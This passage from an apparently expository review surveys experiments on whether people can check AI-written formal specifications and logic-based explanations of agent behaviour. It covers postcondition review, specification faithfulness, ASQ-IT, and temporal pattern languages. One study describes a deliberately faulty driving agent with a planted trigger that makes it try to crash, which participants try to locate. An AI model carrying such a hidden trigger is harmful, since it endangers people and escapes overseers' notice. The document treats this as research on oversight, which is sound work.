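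Lahiri describes the same gap in a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a similar task in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", but an automatic check showed that it was incomplete. The check altered the expected outputs and tested whether the specification rejected them. Across the whole set, such checks found three specifications that experts had mislabelled and two with copying errors they had missed.

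Kaufman and Murali are more optimistic about people's sense of completeness. For the correct postconditions, they compared participants' ratings with the share of planted bugs that each postcondition catches. Postconditions with higher ratings tended to catch more bugs, but the correlation was only 0.18, so differences in the share of bugs caught accounted for about 3% of the variation in how people ranked the postconditions. This shows that people have some sense of completeness, but it is far too weak for a reviewer to rely on.

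### Explanations that accompany the logic

AI models usually explain what they write, and the team expected this to help. They registered that prediction before the experiment. Each postcondition appeared in one of five versions, four with an English comment and one without:

| Comment | How it relates to the postcondition |
|---|---|
| Exact | States the same condition |
| Over-specified | Adds a requirement that the postcondition lacks |
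| Under-specified | Leaves out a requirement |
| Incorrect | Adds one requirement and leaves out another |
| None | The participant sees only the logic |

For the shared-elements function, the under-specified comment did not mention that the elements must be unique. The incorrect comment said that the result contains all the elements the lists share. The function should do this, but the postcondition doesn't check it, and a reader who believed the comment would think that it did.

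Comments did not significantly improve accuracy, even when they were exact. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from exact comments. Each version received only about 144 answers. By a rough calculation that treats the answers as independent, comparing exact comments with no comments would reliably detect only a difference of about 16 percentage points or more. People took longer with an exact comment, about 115 seconds compared with 94 seconds with none.

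Under-specified comments lowered the odds of a right answer by about 40% compared with exact ones (p = 0.037). Over-specified and incorrect comments had no such clear effect. The result for under-specified comments is fragile, because the team did not adjust the significance threshold for the number of possible comparisons between comment types, and a standard adjustment would make the result non-significant.

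People who read an under-specified comment were more confident than people who saw no comment, with average ratings of 4.25 and 3.99 (p = 0.005). Their accuracy was lower, at 54% compared with 63%, but that difference was not significant. People may have felt they understood because an explanation that leaves something out is shorter and simpler than a full one.

### How programmers reach a verdict

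The team found no evidence that complicated logic explains the low score on incorrect postconditions. They measured cyclomatic complexity, which roughly counts the decision points in a piece of code. It averaged 4.85 for incorrect postconditions and 4.28 for correct ones, but this difference did not significantly account for the gap in accuracy (p = 0.50). Two other measures of complexity did not differ significantly between the groups.

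The kind of statement seemed to matter more. People were more accurate at judging postconditions that contained a check on the type of a value, such as whether it is an integer, or an equation between numbers. They tended to do worse on "if-then" statements, which fits older evidence that people reason poorly about conditionals. The team had not planned these comparisons, so the results are leads for further work. Programming experience, skill in Python, experience with assertions and use of AI did not predict accuracy.

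To find out how programmers decide, the team asked ten more developers to think aloud. They chose the three functions with the largest gaps between the two accuracy scores and two with small gaps. Each developer judged three incorrect and two correct postconditions, always with an exact comment. These are the scores for the same functions in the main experiment:

| What the function does | Spotted the incorrect postcondition | Recognised the correct one |
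|---|---|---|
| Finds the elements two lists share | 10% | 92% |
| Checks whether two strings of brackets can be joined so that they balance | 82% | 18% |
| Checks whether any two numbers are close | 18% | 77% |
| Checks whether three numbers are integers and one is the sum of the others | 75% | 82% |
| Finds the largest even number in a range | 60% | 61% |

Most people rejected the correct postcondition for the brackets function, contrary to the usual tendency to approve. Only 10 to 20 people judged each postcondition, so the individual percentages are rough, but they show that this tendency depends heavily on the example.

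The developers used five strategies, often in combination. In clause comparison, the reader matches parts of the postcondition with parts of the description. The close-numbers postcondition, for example, looks right because "two numbers" and "closer than the threshold" both have a counterpart in the logic. In a logic walk-through, the reader follows the data through the statement step by step, and may notice what "i != j" discards. A positive example is a case that passes, such as the list 1.0, 1.2 with the result True, which doesn't reveal the fault. A negative example is a case where a correct result fails, such as the list 2.0, 2.0 with the result True. One such case proves the postcondition is faulty. The fifth strategy was intuition, with no systematic check.

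Clause comparison works well when a requirement is missing. For example, one developer noticed at once that a postcondition didn't require all three numbers to be integers. Clause comparison works badly when every requirement is present but one differs slightly in meaning from the English, as in the close-numbers example.

Developers mostly looked for negative examples when they already suspected a postcondition was wrong. They used such examples in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged a postcondition incorrect, and in 14 of those 18 they did so to confirm an earlier impression. But reviewers most need a counterexample when a faulty postcondition looks correct.

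Intuition was the least reliable strategy. Seven of the 12 verdicts that relied partly on intuition were wrong, compared with four of the other 38. But people may fall back on intuition when a problem is too hard for them, so this doesn't prove that intuition caused the mistakes.

The ten developers did much better than the people in the main experiment. Going by the published counts, they caught 24 of the 30 incorrect postconditions (80%) and recognised 15 of the 20 correct ones (75%). The main experiment's averages for the same five functions were 49% and 66%. Having to explain a verdict to another person may make reviewers look harder for faults. But the group was small and mostly experienced, and nobody was randomly assigned to think aloud or stay silent. Drawing paths, another way of making people work through a rule, had no clear benefit in the robot experiment.

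### Why a high rating does not show comprehension

Many papers on AI-written specifications include a study that asks people only for their opinions. In *SpecSyn*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 17 graduate students five specifications for each of 14 C functions, four from different AI tools and one written by a person. All the students had learned the specification language in a course. They rated from 1 to 5 how much each specification helped them understand the program and how well it captured what the program was meant to do.

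Ma and colleagues had also measured the tools' recall, a score for how much of the hand-written specifications a tool's output covers. The recall figures below are for the tools running on GPT-5:

| Source of the specification | Helps understanding | Captures the purpose | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | 1.61 | 1.62 | 16% |
| Preguss | 2.80 | 2.93 | 31% |
| SpecGen | 4.05 | 3.92 | 60% |
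| SpecSyn | 3.78 | 4.07 | 76% |
| Written by hand | 3.99 | 3.95 | The standard for the others |

The ratings distinguished the poor tools from the good ones, so they are somewhat informative. They did not distinguish SpecGen from SpecSyn, or either tool from the hand-written specifications, although SpecGen's output covered only 60% of what the hand-written ones stated. The students may have overlooked what was missing, or little may have been missing from what they saw, because the recall scores cover 50 whole files, while the students rated single functions for which every tool had produced something.

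Ma and colleagues conclude that their tool's specifications are "meaningful and useful for human understanding", but the ratings show only that people liked them. A student who misreads a specification and so thinks it is right will rate it highly, and researchers can't detect the misreading from the rating. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, nine in ten people approved the incorrect postcondition for shared elements. That postcondition would probably have received excellent ratings if the survey had asked only how well it described the function.

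In *Viverra*, Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026) used ten multiple-choice questions to test how well people understood C programs that GPT-5.1 had generated. At least 20 crowdworkers answered each question from the program alone, and another group answered it with English notes in the code. The notes were translations of logical statements that software had already verified. The notes raised accuracy on eight of the ten questions. On one, about the order in which a program prints its results, accuracy rose from 40% to 100%.

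This is evidence that such notes can help people understand a program. But the researchers built each question around one of the notes, so the notes contained the answers. The readers also never had to decide whether a note was true, as a reviewer must, because a machine had already checked the notes. Wu and colleagues warn that notes covering only part of a program may lead people to believe that all of it is correct.

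### How often AI-written specifications depart from the requirement

The importance of the programmers' 49% depends on how many faulty specifications reach them. The models that wrote the postconditions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment are several generations old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on short, clear tasks. For example, *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) reports that a system built on an open model found the right formal version of 89.7% of the statements in the paper's main test set. The system did worse when the English statement was deliberately wrong, because the models tended to write something that looked valid.

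Results for temporal logic are similar. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), language models translated most requirements almost perfectly within a few attempts but kept failing on two. Requirements about permission or exclusion were generally harder to translate, even when the English was short and simple.

Models do much worse when they write specifications for programs that may contain bugs. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 903 faulty C programs submitted to programming contests. The models were given the contest's requirement and the faulty code, but not told about the fault, and asked to write a specification. Each program should fail verification against a faithful specification, because it doesn't meet the requirement.

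| Specifications for 903 faulty programs | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the requirement | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Unfaithful, and verification failed | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Verified because it repeats the program's fault | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Verified because it is too weak to expose the fault | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Impossible to classify | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Not valid in the specification language | 176 | 413 | 390 |

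Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the programs. This probably understates what current AI can do, because the researchers had turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning and their automatic method could not classify a third of GPT-5.5's specifications. In a sample of 50 that people also examined, the method classified seven of GPT-5.5's specifications as faithful, while the people judged 15 to be faithful.

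The software rejects most of the failures before a human reviewer would see them, but the few that pass are dangerous. GPT-5.5 wrote 33 specifications that allowed a faulty program through, or 4% of the total. For a set of 500 correct programs, it wrote 126 specifications that passed. If a team sent only verified programs to a reviewer, about one in five of those verified with GPT-5.5's specifications would be faulty, compared with about half for the other two models. These shares depend on the mix of programs, and the programs tested here included nearly twice as many faulty ones as correct ones.

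Specifications that repeat the program's fault are particularly hard to catch by clause comparison. Suppose the requirement asks for the larger of two numbers, but the code returns the smaller. A model that follows the code will write that the result is the smaller number. This specification matches the code, so only someone who compares it with the requirement will see the problem. Kaufman and Murali told their survey participants that the code was right, so participants could safely use it as a guide, but reviewers of AI-written programs don't have that assurance.

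Weak specifications are common too. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 specifications for Java programs, most written by language models and some by older automatic tools. All had passed a verifier, but 23% had no postcondition. In tests, only 36% both accepted at least three quarters of the right results and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones.

One of their examples is a function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. The verified postcondition requires a lower-case letter to become some capital letter, so a program that turned "a" into "Q" would satisfy it. It also doesn't restrict what happens to capitals. A hurried reader could easily mistake it for a description of swapping case.

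Misu and colleagues improved the specifications written by a coding agent running on gpt-6.1-sol by giving it better feedback. The agent saw separate scores for how often its specification rejected correct results and how often it accepted wrong ones. The share of tasks with an adequate specification rose from 60% to 75% on one set of programs and from 25% to 41% on a harder set. These scores compare the specification with what the program does, so a specification can score well even if the program itself does the wrong thing.

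AI can also review specifications. In *claimcheck* (2026), leading models judged whether formal statements matched written requirements. On Dafny programs, they disputed 20% of the faithful specifications and missed a quarter of the mismatches created by altering the requirement. Kaufman and Murali's programmers rejected 26% of the correct postconditions and approved 51% of the incorrect ones. The materials were different, so the figures don't establish that AI is the better judge, but the models' rates of rejecting good specifications and approving bad ones were much closer together than the programmers' rates.

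## Do people predict an AI system better when its reasons are given in logic?

A reader judging a whole rule has to consider every run it allows, but a reader has less to consider when an explanation covers a single event. Someone overseeing a parcel robot may only want to know why it stopped, or whether it will stop at the next door. Researchers have tried several uses of logic for such questions, asking participants to search recordings of an agent, predict its next action, judge whether a team of robots could carry out a plan, or learn to play a game from a program's rules.

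### Searching an agent's behaviour with menus

The most favourable results come from ASQ-IT, a system that lets people with no training in logic search recordings of an AI agent. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, tested it on a simulated car that had learned to drive on a four-lane highway through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. The system works in six steps:

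1. The researchers run the agent in the simulator and record every state.
2. An expert chooses facts that users are likely to ask about, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car", and writes a short function that works out each fact from the cars' coordinates. This turns each recording into a trace.
3. The user fills in drop-down menus for the first frame, the last frame and what happens in between.
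4. ASQ-IT converts these choices into an LTLf formula, and the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a trace state by state and accepts it if the formula is true.
5. The program reads the recording forwards until it reaches the end of a stretch that satisfies the formula, then backwards to find where that stretch begins.
6. The user watches the stretch as a video, and can then change the query and try again.

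Suppose a user wants clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4, and at some point is no longer behind a car. ASQ-IT builds this formula:

lane1 ∧ behind ∧ F(¬behind) ∧ F(G(lane4))

On a finite trace, F(G(lane4)) means the car is in lane 4 in the last frame. The user doesn't need to know this, because the menus hide the formula.

The menus offer 30,000 queries about the highway, each made up of a start, an end and a condition on what happens between them. Users cannot nest operators freely or leave out a G by mistake. They also cannot ask for a car that goes from lane 1 to lane 4 and back, although an earlier version allowed this. Amitai and colleagues narrowed the choices after pilot studies in which people typed requests that were too vague to translate, such as "The Frog can jump longer".

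The paper's formula for one of the earlier designs has the form start → (¬down U end). This is a mistake, because any clip that begins somewhere other than start satisfies it. The final menus avoid the problem by joining the parts with "and".

In the first user study, 40 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, had about ten minutes of training and then tried out the system. The researchers excluded two who had finished unusually fast. The other 38 answered six questions with four options each. They had to choose the query that could have produced a video, the query that fitted a description, or the description that fitted a query. About 90% answered correctly on four of the questions, and scores on all six were significantly above the 25% expected from guessing.

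Two mistakes caused about 90% of the wrong answers. Some people mixed up "behind" and "in front of". Others ignored the condition on the middle of the clip, the part of the query that requires the most reasoning about time. In one question, all four options fitted the video's first and last frames, so only this condition distinguished them.

Participants could keep using ASQ-IT while they answered. Amitai and colleagues note that the tool turns queries into videos, so it could not answer the questions directly. But a participant could enter one of the four queries and compare the resulting clips with the video in the question. The scores therefore measure how well people answer with the tool available, not whether they can predict what the car will do.

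### Looking for a planted fault

The second study asked people to find out what made a car misbehave. Amitai and colleagues built a faulty agent by combining two ways of driving. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car just below it on the screen, and from then on it tried to crash. The 13 participants were graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five used HIGHLIGHTS, an earlier program that selects important moments from recordings of an agent. The HIGHLIGHTS group was offered 40 videos in a fixed order.

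Participants first practised on a different faulty car by choosing the trigger from a list of four. All eight ASQ-IT users worked through the options until they reached the right one. They then watched two videos of the crashing car, suggested possible triggers, and tested their ideas with the tool. The researchers gave 3 points for the exact trigger, 2 for a list of guesses that included it, 1 for a partly right answer and 0 for an unrelated one.

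| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before testing ideas | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average final score | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| People whose score rose | 4 | 1 |
| People whose score fell | 0 | 3 |
| People who named the exact trigger in the end | 4 | 1 |

These results favour ASQ-IT, but the groups are very small. If the tool made no difference, a split of exact answers at least this favourable to ASQ-IT would occur by chance about three times in ten. The scoring also exaggerates the changes, because the final answer had to be a single trigger and so nobody who had earned 2 points for a list could stay at 2.

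How people used the tools is more informative. Four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users had the right trigger among their first guesses, but three of those four gave it up for a vaguer one. One HIGHLIGHTS user said that watching the same behaviour again would not help, because the task was to refute a guess. Five ASQ-IT users had the right trigger at some point, and four of them kept it. One of these checked the idea "lane 2, above another car" by requesting clips of the car above another car in other lanes. People who judge rules in their heads often fail to look for such test cases, and ASQ-IT made those cases easy to request.

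The task was still much easier than finding an unknown fault, because participants knew that the car was faulty and what it did wrong, and the trigger consisted of two facts that were on the menus. If the car had misbehaved above a certain speed, participants could not have specified that condition, and speed was among the things that people in the first study most often wanted to add. The comparison was with videos that users could not choose, so an ordinary search filter without temporal logic might have helped as much.

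### Predicting an action from a logical statement

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, Booth, Muise and Shah (2019) gave people a logical statement of when an agent takes an action, whereas ASQ-IT's users drew their own conclusions from videos. The 25 participants, recruited at MIT, each answered 60 questions. Each question described a situation, and the participant had to work out whether the agent would take the action. The agents drove on a highway, sorted casualties in an emergency or played a hand game called chopsticks.

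One driver, for example, merges left if there is no vehicle on its left and there is one in front or on its right. The same condition can take several forms:

| Form | The driver merges left when |
|---|---|
| Alternatives, each made of joint conditions | (¬left ∧ front) ∨ (¬left ∧ right) |
| Joint conditions, each made of alternatives | ¬left ∧ (front ∨ right) |
| "Not" applied to a whole group | ¬(left ∨ (¬front ∧ ¬right)) |

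Many researchers assume that disjunctive normal form (top row) is the easiest to read. Participants saw the statements as indented English lists, with phrases such as "all of" and "none of" in place of symbols.

Participants got 92.6% of the answers right and took 32.5 seconds per question on average. Disjunctive normal form did not make them significantly more accurate, faster or more confident. The length of a statement affected their speed and confidence but not their accuracy. Subject matter clearly affected all three, and 17 of the 25 participants called chopsticks the hardest topic, partly because it involved arithmetic.

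Applying "not" to a whole group seemed to reduce accuracy (p = 0.046). That evidence is weak on its own, because Booth and colleagues tested six logical properties against three outcomes. About one of 18 such tests will pass the usual threshold by chance, and three did, all narrowly. But when they asked which logical words were hard, 23 of the 25 participants named "none of". This fits the older finding that people have trouble reasoning backwards from a "not".

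Participants were also more confident when they were right (p < 0.001), whereas people who judged rules for robots were almost equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Perhaps people notice when they lose track of a calculation, but not when they fail to think of a dangerous case.

This task required participants to replace each condition with true or false and calculate the result for a single moment. No statement contained a temporal operator. The researchers dropped two logical forms after people in pilot studies refused to work through the long statements those forms produced.

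The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much the logic improved people's predictions. In the design the paper describes, 48 of the 60 questions were about agents that behaved sensibly, and people could often have guessed what those agents would do without an explanation.

### Judging whether a team can carry out a plan

Temporal logic played a larger part in an experiment on teams of robots, although participants never saw it. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, built a program that answers questions about the order in which robots do their tasks. A user might ask, for example, why robots I and II don't clear an obstacle together before robot II puts out a fire by itself. The program turns the suggested order of tasks into a formula:

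P>0[F(obstacle ∧ F(fire))]

The formula is true if there is any chance that the named robots will remove the obstacle and later fight the fire. The program checks it against a simplified model of the team, built from recorded runs. If the model contains no such run, the program simulates more runs that start like the suggested plan. If it still finds none, it looks for what the successful runs have in common and reports this in English, using templates.

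In the paper's example, three robots have to fight a fire, clear an obstacle and rescue a victim. Participants saw one plan that works and one that fails, with two reasons for the failure. The robots must fight the fire before they clear the obstacle, and Robot I needs Robot III's help to rescue the victim. Participants then had to decide whether a new plan was feasible. It was not, because it had Robot I rescue the victim alone.

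All 88 participants answered four such questions with these explanations and four with explanations from an adapted older method. They averaged 3.1 out of 4 correct with the new explanations and 0.6 with the old ones. But the old method stops at the first failure, so in the example it gives only the reason about the fire, from which nobody could work out the answer. The experiment therefore shows that people can apply a relevant fact when they have it, but not that logic is a better way to present that fact, since both explanations were in plain English.

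Participants rated the new explanations significantly higher on four of seven qualities, including how well they helped participants understand the mission. Surprisingly, completeness was not one of the four, although the statement participants rated defined it as having all the information needed to answer the questions. Many people apparently did not notice that the old explanations left out information they needed.

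The word "must" in these explanations is also stronger than the evidence supports. The program infers that the robots must fight the fire first because it found no run in which they cleared the obstacle before fighting the fire. The extra simulations reduce the risk of a mistake, but the robots could still do something that never happened in the recordings.

### Learning a machine's strategy

A person who has learned an agent's strategy can predict its moves without help. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) tested whether rules that a program had learned could teach people to play a game. They disguised noughts and crosses as a contest for islands and resources so that participants would not rely on what they already knew.

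The program's rules refer to "pairs". A player has a pair if they hold two of the three places needed for a win and the third is free. The rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none, because the opponent can block only one pair. The rule for winning in three moves is longer. You make a move that leaves you with exactly one pair, the opponent's reply removes it, and you then apply the two-move rule to the new position.

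Ai and colleagues recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed results from 58 whose scores on a first test were close to the average. Half of these studied example positions with the correct moves marked. The other half also saw the rules explained in words and pictures. The researchers defined the effect of an explanation as the accuracy of people who had it minus the accuracy of people who did not. The explanations had no clear effect on one-move wins. They improved play on two-move wins (p = 0.028) and worsened it on three-move wins (p = 0.005).

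The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. Because three kinds of position were tested, a standard correction lowers the threshold for significance to about 0.017, and only the harm meets it. Other experiments also gave little support for the benefit. Three earlier ones with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, and a group of nine students who played the island version was too small to support a conclusion.

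Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call a cognitive window. If a rule is too complex, people learn only part of it and play worse than if they had worked things out themselves. If applying a rule takes as much effort as solving the problem directly, it brings no benefit. This second condition would explain the one-move wins, where a player only has to spot the winning move. The idea is plausible, but this experiment is a weak test of it because the researchers used the same participants' written answers, after the experiment, to estimate how complex a rule people can learn, and then found that the harmful rule exceeded that limit.

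*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment that taught people to choose tests that locate a broken part in an electrical circuit. With eight suspect parts, a test that splits them four and four gives one bit of information, while a test that singles out one part gives about 0.54 bits on average. A program learned to choose the more informative tests using a set of logical rules, and language models turned the rules into English. These explanations gave people no advantage over learning from examples alone, even though AI judges had rated them above handmade templates. Short explanations by experts helped only people who had started with higher scores. The authors call these results exploratory.

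### Comparing a plan with an alternative

Many people who ask why a system did something want to know why it didn't do something else. In *A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning*, Liu, McAreavey and Liu (2024) let users ask this kind of question about a program that schedules household appliances to keep the electricity bill low. A user who wonders why the washing machine runs at night can add a requirement that it run in the morning. The program finds the cheapest schedule that meets all the requirements, shows it beside the original, and reports how much the bill rises.

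The study had 128 participants, who looked at schedules for two invented people: Alice, who works office hours, and Bob, who works nights. Sixty-three of them had to ask at least five questions about each schedule. The other 65 could only look. Afterwards, everyone rated the schedules from 1 to 7:

| | Alice: with and without questions | Bob: with and without questions |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 5.58 and 5.22 (p = 0.055) | 5.33 and 5.08 (p = 0.169) |
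| Satisfied with the schedule | 5.72 and 5.34 (p = 0.033) | 5.63 and 5.02 (p = 0.010) |
| Schedule will be useful | 5.94 and 5.57 (p = 0.029) | 5.58 and 5.20 (p = 0.076) |

The differences in understanding were not significant. Liu and colleagues used one-sided tests, which detect only differences in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would double each p value, and only satisfaction with Bob's schedule would remain significant. People who could ask questions spent a median of 55 minutes on the study, compared with 15 for the others, mostly because they had to wait for the program to compute answers.

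The study did not test whether participants could predict a schedule or spot a bad one. Participants who had asked questions expressed fewer doubts about the timing of tasks in their comments. This was reasonable because the schedules were the cheapest that met the stated requirements, but the same explanations might have reassured participants about a bad schedule.

In the remaining comments, several people pointed out that the dryer should run after the washing machine has finished, which the program did not require. The researchers had considered this rule but left it out for simplicity and to save computing time. Validation requires people to notice missing rules like this one, but these participants probably relied more on their knowledge of laundry than on the explanation, which contained only schedules and costs.

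### Sufficient reasons and minimal changes

The explanations in these experiments allow for error about what counts as a reason, but logicians define reasons more strictly. For Fionda and colleagues, an abductive explanation is a sufficient reason for the verdict on a trace. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of changes that would reverse the verdict, meaning that none of the changes can be left out.

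Suppose a robot must stop one second after a person comes near. The rule is G(near → X(stop)), and the robot never stops during this run:

{near}, {near}, {}

The run breaks the rule twice, so it has two sufficient reasons and four minimal changes:

| Why did the run break the rule? | What would have made it obey? |
|---|---|
| Someone was near in the first second and the robot did not stop in the second | The robot stops in the second and third seconds |
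| Someone was near in the second second and the robot did not stop in the third | Nobody is near in the first or second second |
| | Nobody is near in the first second, and the robot stops in the third |
| | Nobody is near in the second second, and the robot stops in the second |

Every change in the right-hand column alters at least one fact from each reason on the left, because a sufficient reason that stays intact still guarantees the verdict. Fionda and colleagues prove that this holds in general, so a program that has all the explanations of one kind can work out all those of the other kind.

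Only the top entry in the right-hand column describes something the robot could have done alone. The other three involve removing a person from its path. The logic treats every fact as equally easy to change, so someone has to decide which changes are worth showing. The number of changes can also grow quickly. If the robot ignored a person 12 times in a row, there would be 12 sufficient reasons and 4,096 minimal changes.

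Real cases are less regular, but their explanations are still long. In six event logs, the median minimal change contained 12 to 20 facts, depending on the log, counting only the cases that the researchers' program could analyse completely. Few people would find it useful to hear that changing 15 facts would have changed the outcome. Both kinds of explanation also account only for the verdict on a run, not for why the robot failed to stop, which might be due to a faulty sensor or a badly trained controller.

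Nobody appears to have tested these explanations on people. Fionda and colleagues measured only how fast a program can find them. On average, the program took 0.09 seconds to find a first sufficient reason and about one second to find a first minimal change. A test with people could show them one explanation of a broken rule and ask which of several new runs would also break the rule.

### Which tasks logic has helped with

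The clearest successes are on narrow tasks. People can apply a short logical condition to a single situation with few mistakes and match simple menu queries to videos. Learned rules helped people play one kind of game position but made their play worse on another. In the robot-team experiment, the benefit came from facts that the other explanations left out. In the scheduling study, the benefit appeared only in people's opinions.

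Only the ASQ-IT study asked people to find a fault in an AI agent, and four of eight succeeded. They already knew about the fault and were looking for its trigger, and they could choose the relevant facts from a menu. The result suggests that logical reasons can help an engineer who has seen a robot misbehave find out why. It is much weaker evidence that they would alert an overseer to a fault nobody has noticed.

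Booth and colleagues came close to testing this. Some of their questions were about badly designed agents, including a driver that merges left when there is a vehicle on its left and its exit is not next. They asked participants to work out whether this driver would merge, but not whether it was safe.

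## Does writing the logic in English solve the problem?

The menus in Amitai and colleagues' ASQ-IT let people query a car's behaviour without seeing a formula. Engineers do something similar for whole specifications with pattern languages, which are fixed sets of English sentence templates, each with an exact logical meaning. The engineer fills in the blanks, and software produces the formula. People can then discuss the sentence while a verifier uses the formula, provided that they take the sentence to mean what the formula means.

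### How a pattern language works

Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published the best-known collection of patterns in the late 1990s. Each requirement in it combines a pattern with a scope. The pattern specifies what must happen, for example that something never occurs (absence), always holds (universality), comes before something else (precedence) or follows it (response). The scope specifies which part of the run the pattern applies to. Gallegos, Ochoa and colleagues report in *A Property Specification Tool for Generating Formal Specifications* that three patterns, response, universality and absence, covered 80% of the 580 properties that Dwyer's team sampled.

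Here is the response pattern for the parcel robot in three scopes. The formulas follow Mondragon and Salamah's *Supporting Documentation for the 2003 SPS-Prospec Experiment* (2005). W stands for "weak until", which doesn't require its right side ever to become true.

| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| Globally, if there is a request, then a delivery eventually follows | G(request → F(deliver)) |
| After the shift starts, if there is a request, then a delivery eventually follows | (¬start) W (start ∧ G(request → F(deliver))) |
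| Before shutdown, if there is a request, then a delivery eventually follows | F(shutdown) → ((request → (¬shutdown U (deliver ∧ ¬shutdown))) U shutdown) |

The third sentence is as easy to read as the first, although its formula is much harder. But the sentence leaves open whether the robot may ignore requests if it never shuts down. Under the formula, it may ignore every request, because the formula requires nothing in that case.

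In 2005, Sascha Konrad and Betty Cheng added time limits to the patterns and gave them a restricted English grammar. Later versions worded one of their templates as "if R holds, then S holds after at most T time units".

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) is a working tool of this kind. The slots in its restricted English, FRETish, include the condition, component, timing and response. A rule for the robot might read "when person_near the robot shall within 1 second satisfy stopped". FRET translates such sentences into metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to LTL. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* explains that other programs can then check whether any system could meet the requirements, or whether a particular model does. These checks cannot detect that a sentence requires something the engineer did not intend.

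FRET therefore also shows each requirement as a diagram and as a formula, so that writers can compare them with what they meant. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues consider this support necessary but argue that the sentences should already match people's intuitions. They tested whether the sentences of their own language match them.

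### Reading the Hanfor patterns

The language, HanforPL, comes from the University of Freiburg and builds on Konrad and Cheng's patterns. Henkel and colleagues surveyed 37 people, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers, recruited from their own contacts and from contacts at a car manufacturer. The survey covered 17 of the language's 27 patterns, all 17 with the scope "globally". They favoured patterns that are common in the car industry or contain phrases they suspected were ambiguous.

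For each pattern, participants saw four timing diagrams. Each diagram showed when facts such as R and S were true during a short run, and participants decided whether the run satisfied the sentence, for a total of 68 yes-or-no questions. The researchers verified the diagrams with software. They excluded one person who had misunderstood the task and given the same answer throughout.

The 26 people with no training in HanforPL got 75% of the answers right, and the ten with some training got 79%. The difference was not significant, but a comparison with only ten trained people could easily miss a moderate benefit from training. Guessing would score 50%, so 75% is halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

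"Untrained" here means only that people had not learned HanforPL. Of the 36 participants, 30 rated their experience with formal logic at 3 or more out of 5. Participants with more logic experience tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.65), while experience in requirements engineering was not significantly correlated with scores. The study therefore provides little evidence about how laypeople would read the sentences.

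Scores for whole patterns ranged from 99% for "R holds" down to 53% for a pattern that requires T to follow whenever R comes on for no longer than a set time. Much of the variation came from a few phrases:

| Phrase | Meaning in HanforPL | Competing reading | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "once R becomes satisfied" | R changes from false to true during the run | R also counts if it is true from the start | 11–17% |
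| "then T holds afterwards" | T holds immediately afterwards | T may come at any later time | 42–53% |
| "R holds after at most d seconds" | R stays true from second d at the latest | R only has to be true for a while | 53% |
| "if R holds, then S holds as well" | S may also hold without R | S may hold only with R | 64% |
| "if R holds, then S holds after at most d seconds" | S is true for a while within d seconds | S has to stay true | 89–92% |

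The first phrase produced the four lowest scores in the survey. Suppose the rule for the parcel robot is "once the brake becomes applied, it holds for at least 2 seconds". In one run, the brake is on from the start, goes off after one second and stays off. Under HanforPL, this run satisfies the rule, because the brake never changes from off to on during the run. Most participants judged that such runs break the rule. They seem to have assumed that the brake was off before the recording began, which is reasonable for a real machine.

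Knowing logic hardly helped. Among the 30 people with experience of it, between 13% and 20% answered these four questions correctly. The mistake matters for safety because readers who make it think the rule covers start-up, when a robot switched on with its brake applied could release the brake at once without breaking the rule.

Between 78% and 97% of answers correctly applied the rule every time R became true, so the researchers' further worry that people would take "once" to mean "the first time" was mostly unfounded.

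"After at most" misled people for a different reason: HanforPL gives it two meanings. Suppose the robot's lamp comes on at second 1 and goes off for good at second 3 of a five-second run. Someone is near the robot only during the first half-second. Compare two rules, with rough equivalents in STL:

| Rule | Rough STL equivalent | Does the run satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp holds after at most 2 seconds | G[2,5](lamp) | No, because the lamp goes off again |
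| If a person is near, then the lamp holds after at most 2 seconds | G(near → F[0,2](lamp)) | Yes, because the lamp comes on in time |

The team had accidentally introduced this inconsistency when extending the language. They noticed it while preparing the survey and kept both versions to find out which meaning readers preferred. Nearly everyone understood the version with a condition, but participants split almost evenly on the version without one.

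People also disagreed about whether a response may coincide with its trigger. In one diagram, R and S were true together from the start, so S had met its one-second deadline. Only 47% accepted this run. Henkel and colleagues suggest that participants imagined a physical cause, which takes time to have an effect.

Some participants also misread plain "if". About a third thought that S without R broke the rule "if R holds, then S holds as well", and nine of the 36 made this mistake on both questions that tested it. The practitioners in Fischbach and colleagues' study disagreed on the same point when they read ordinary requirements.

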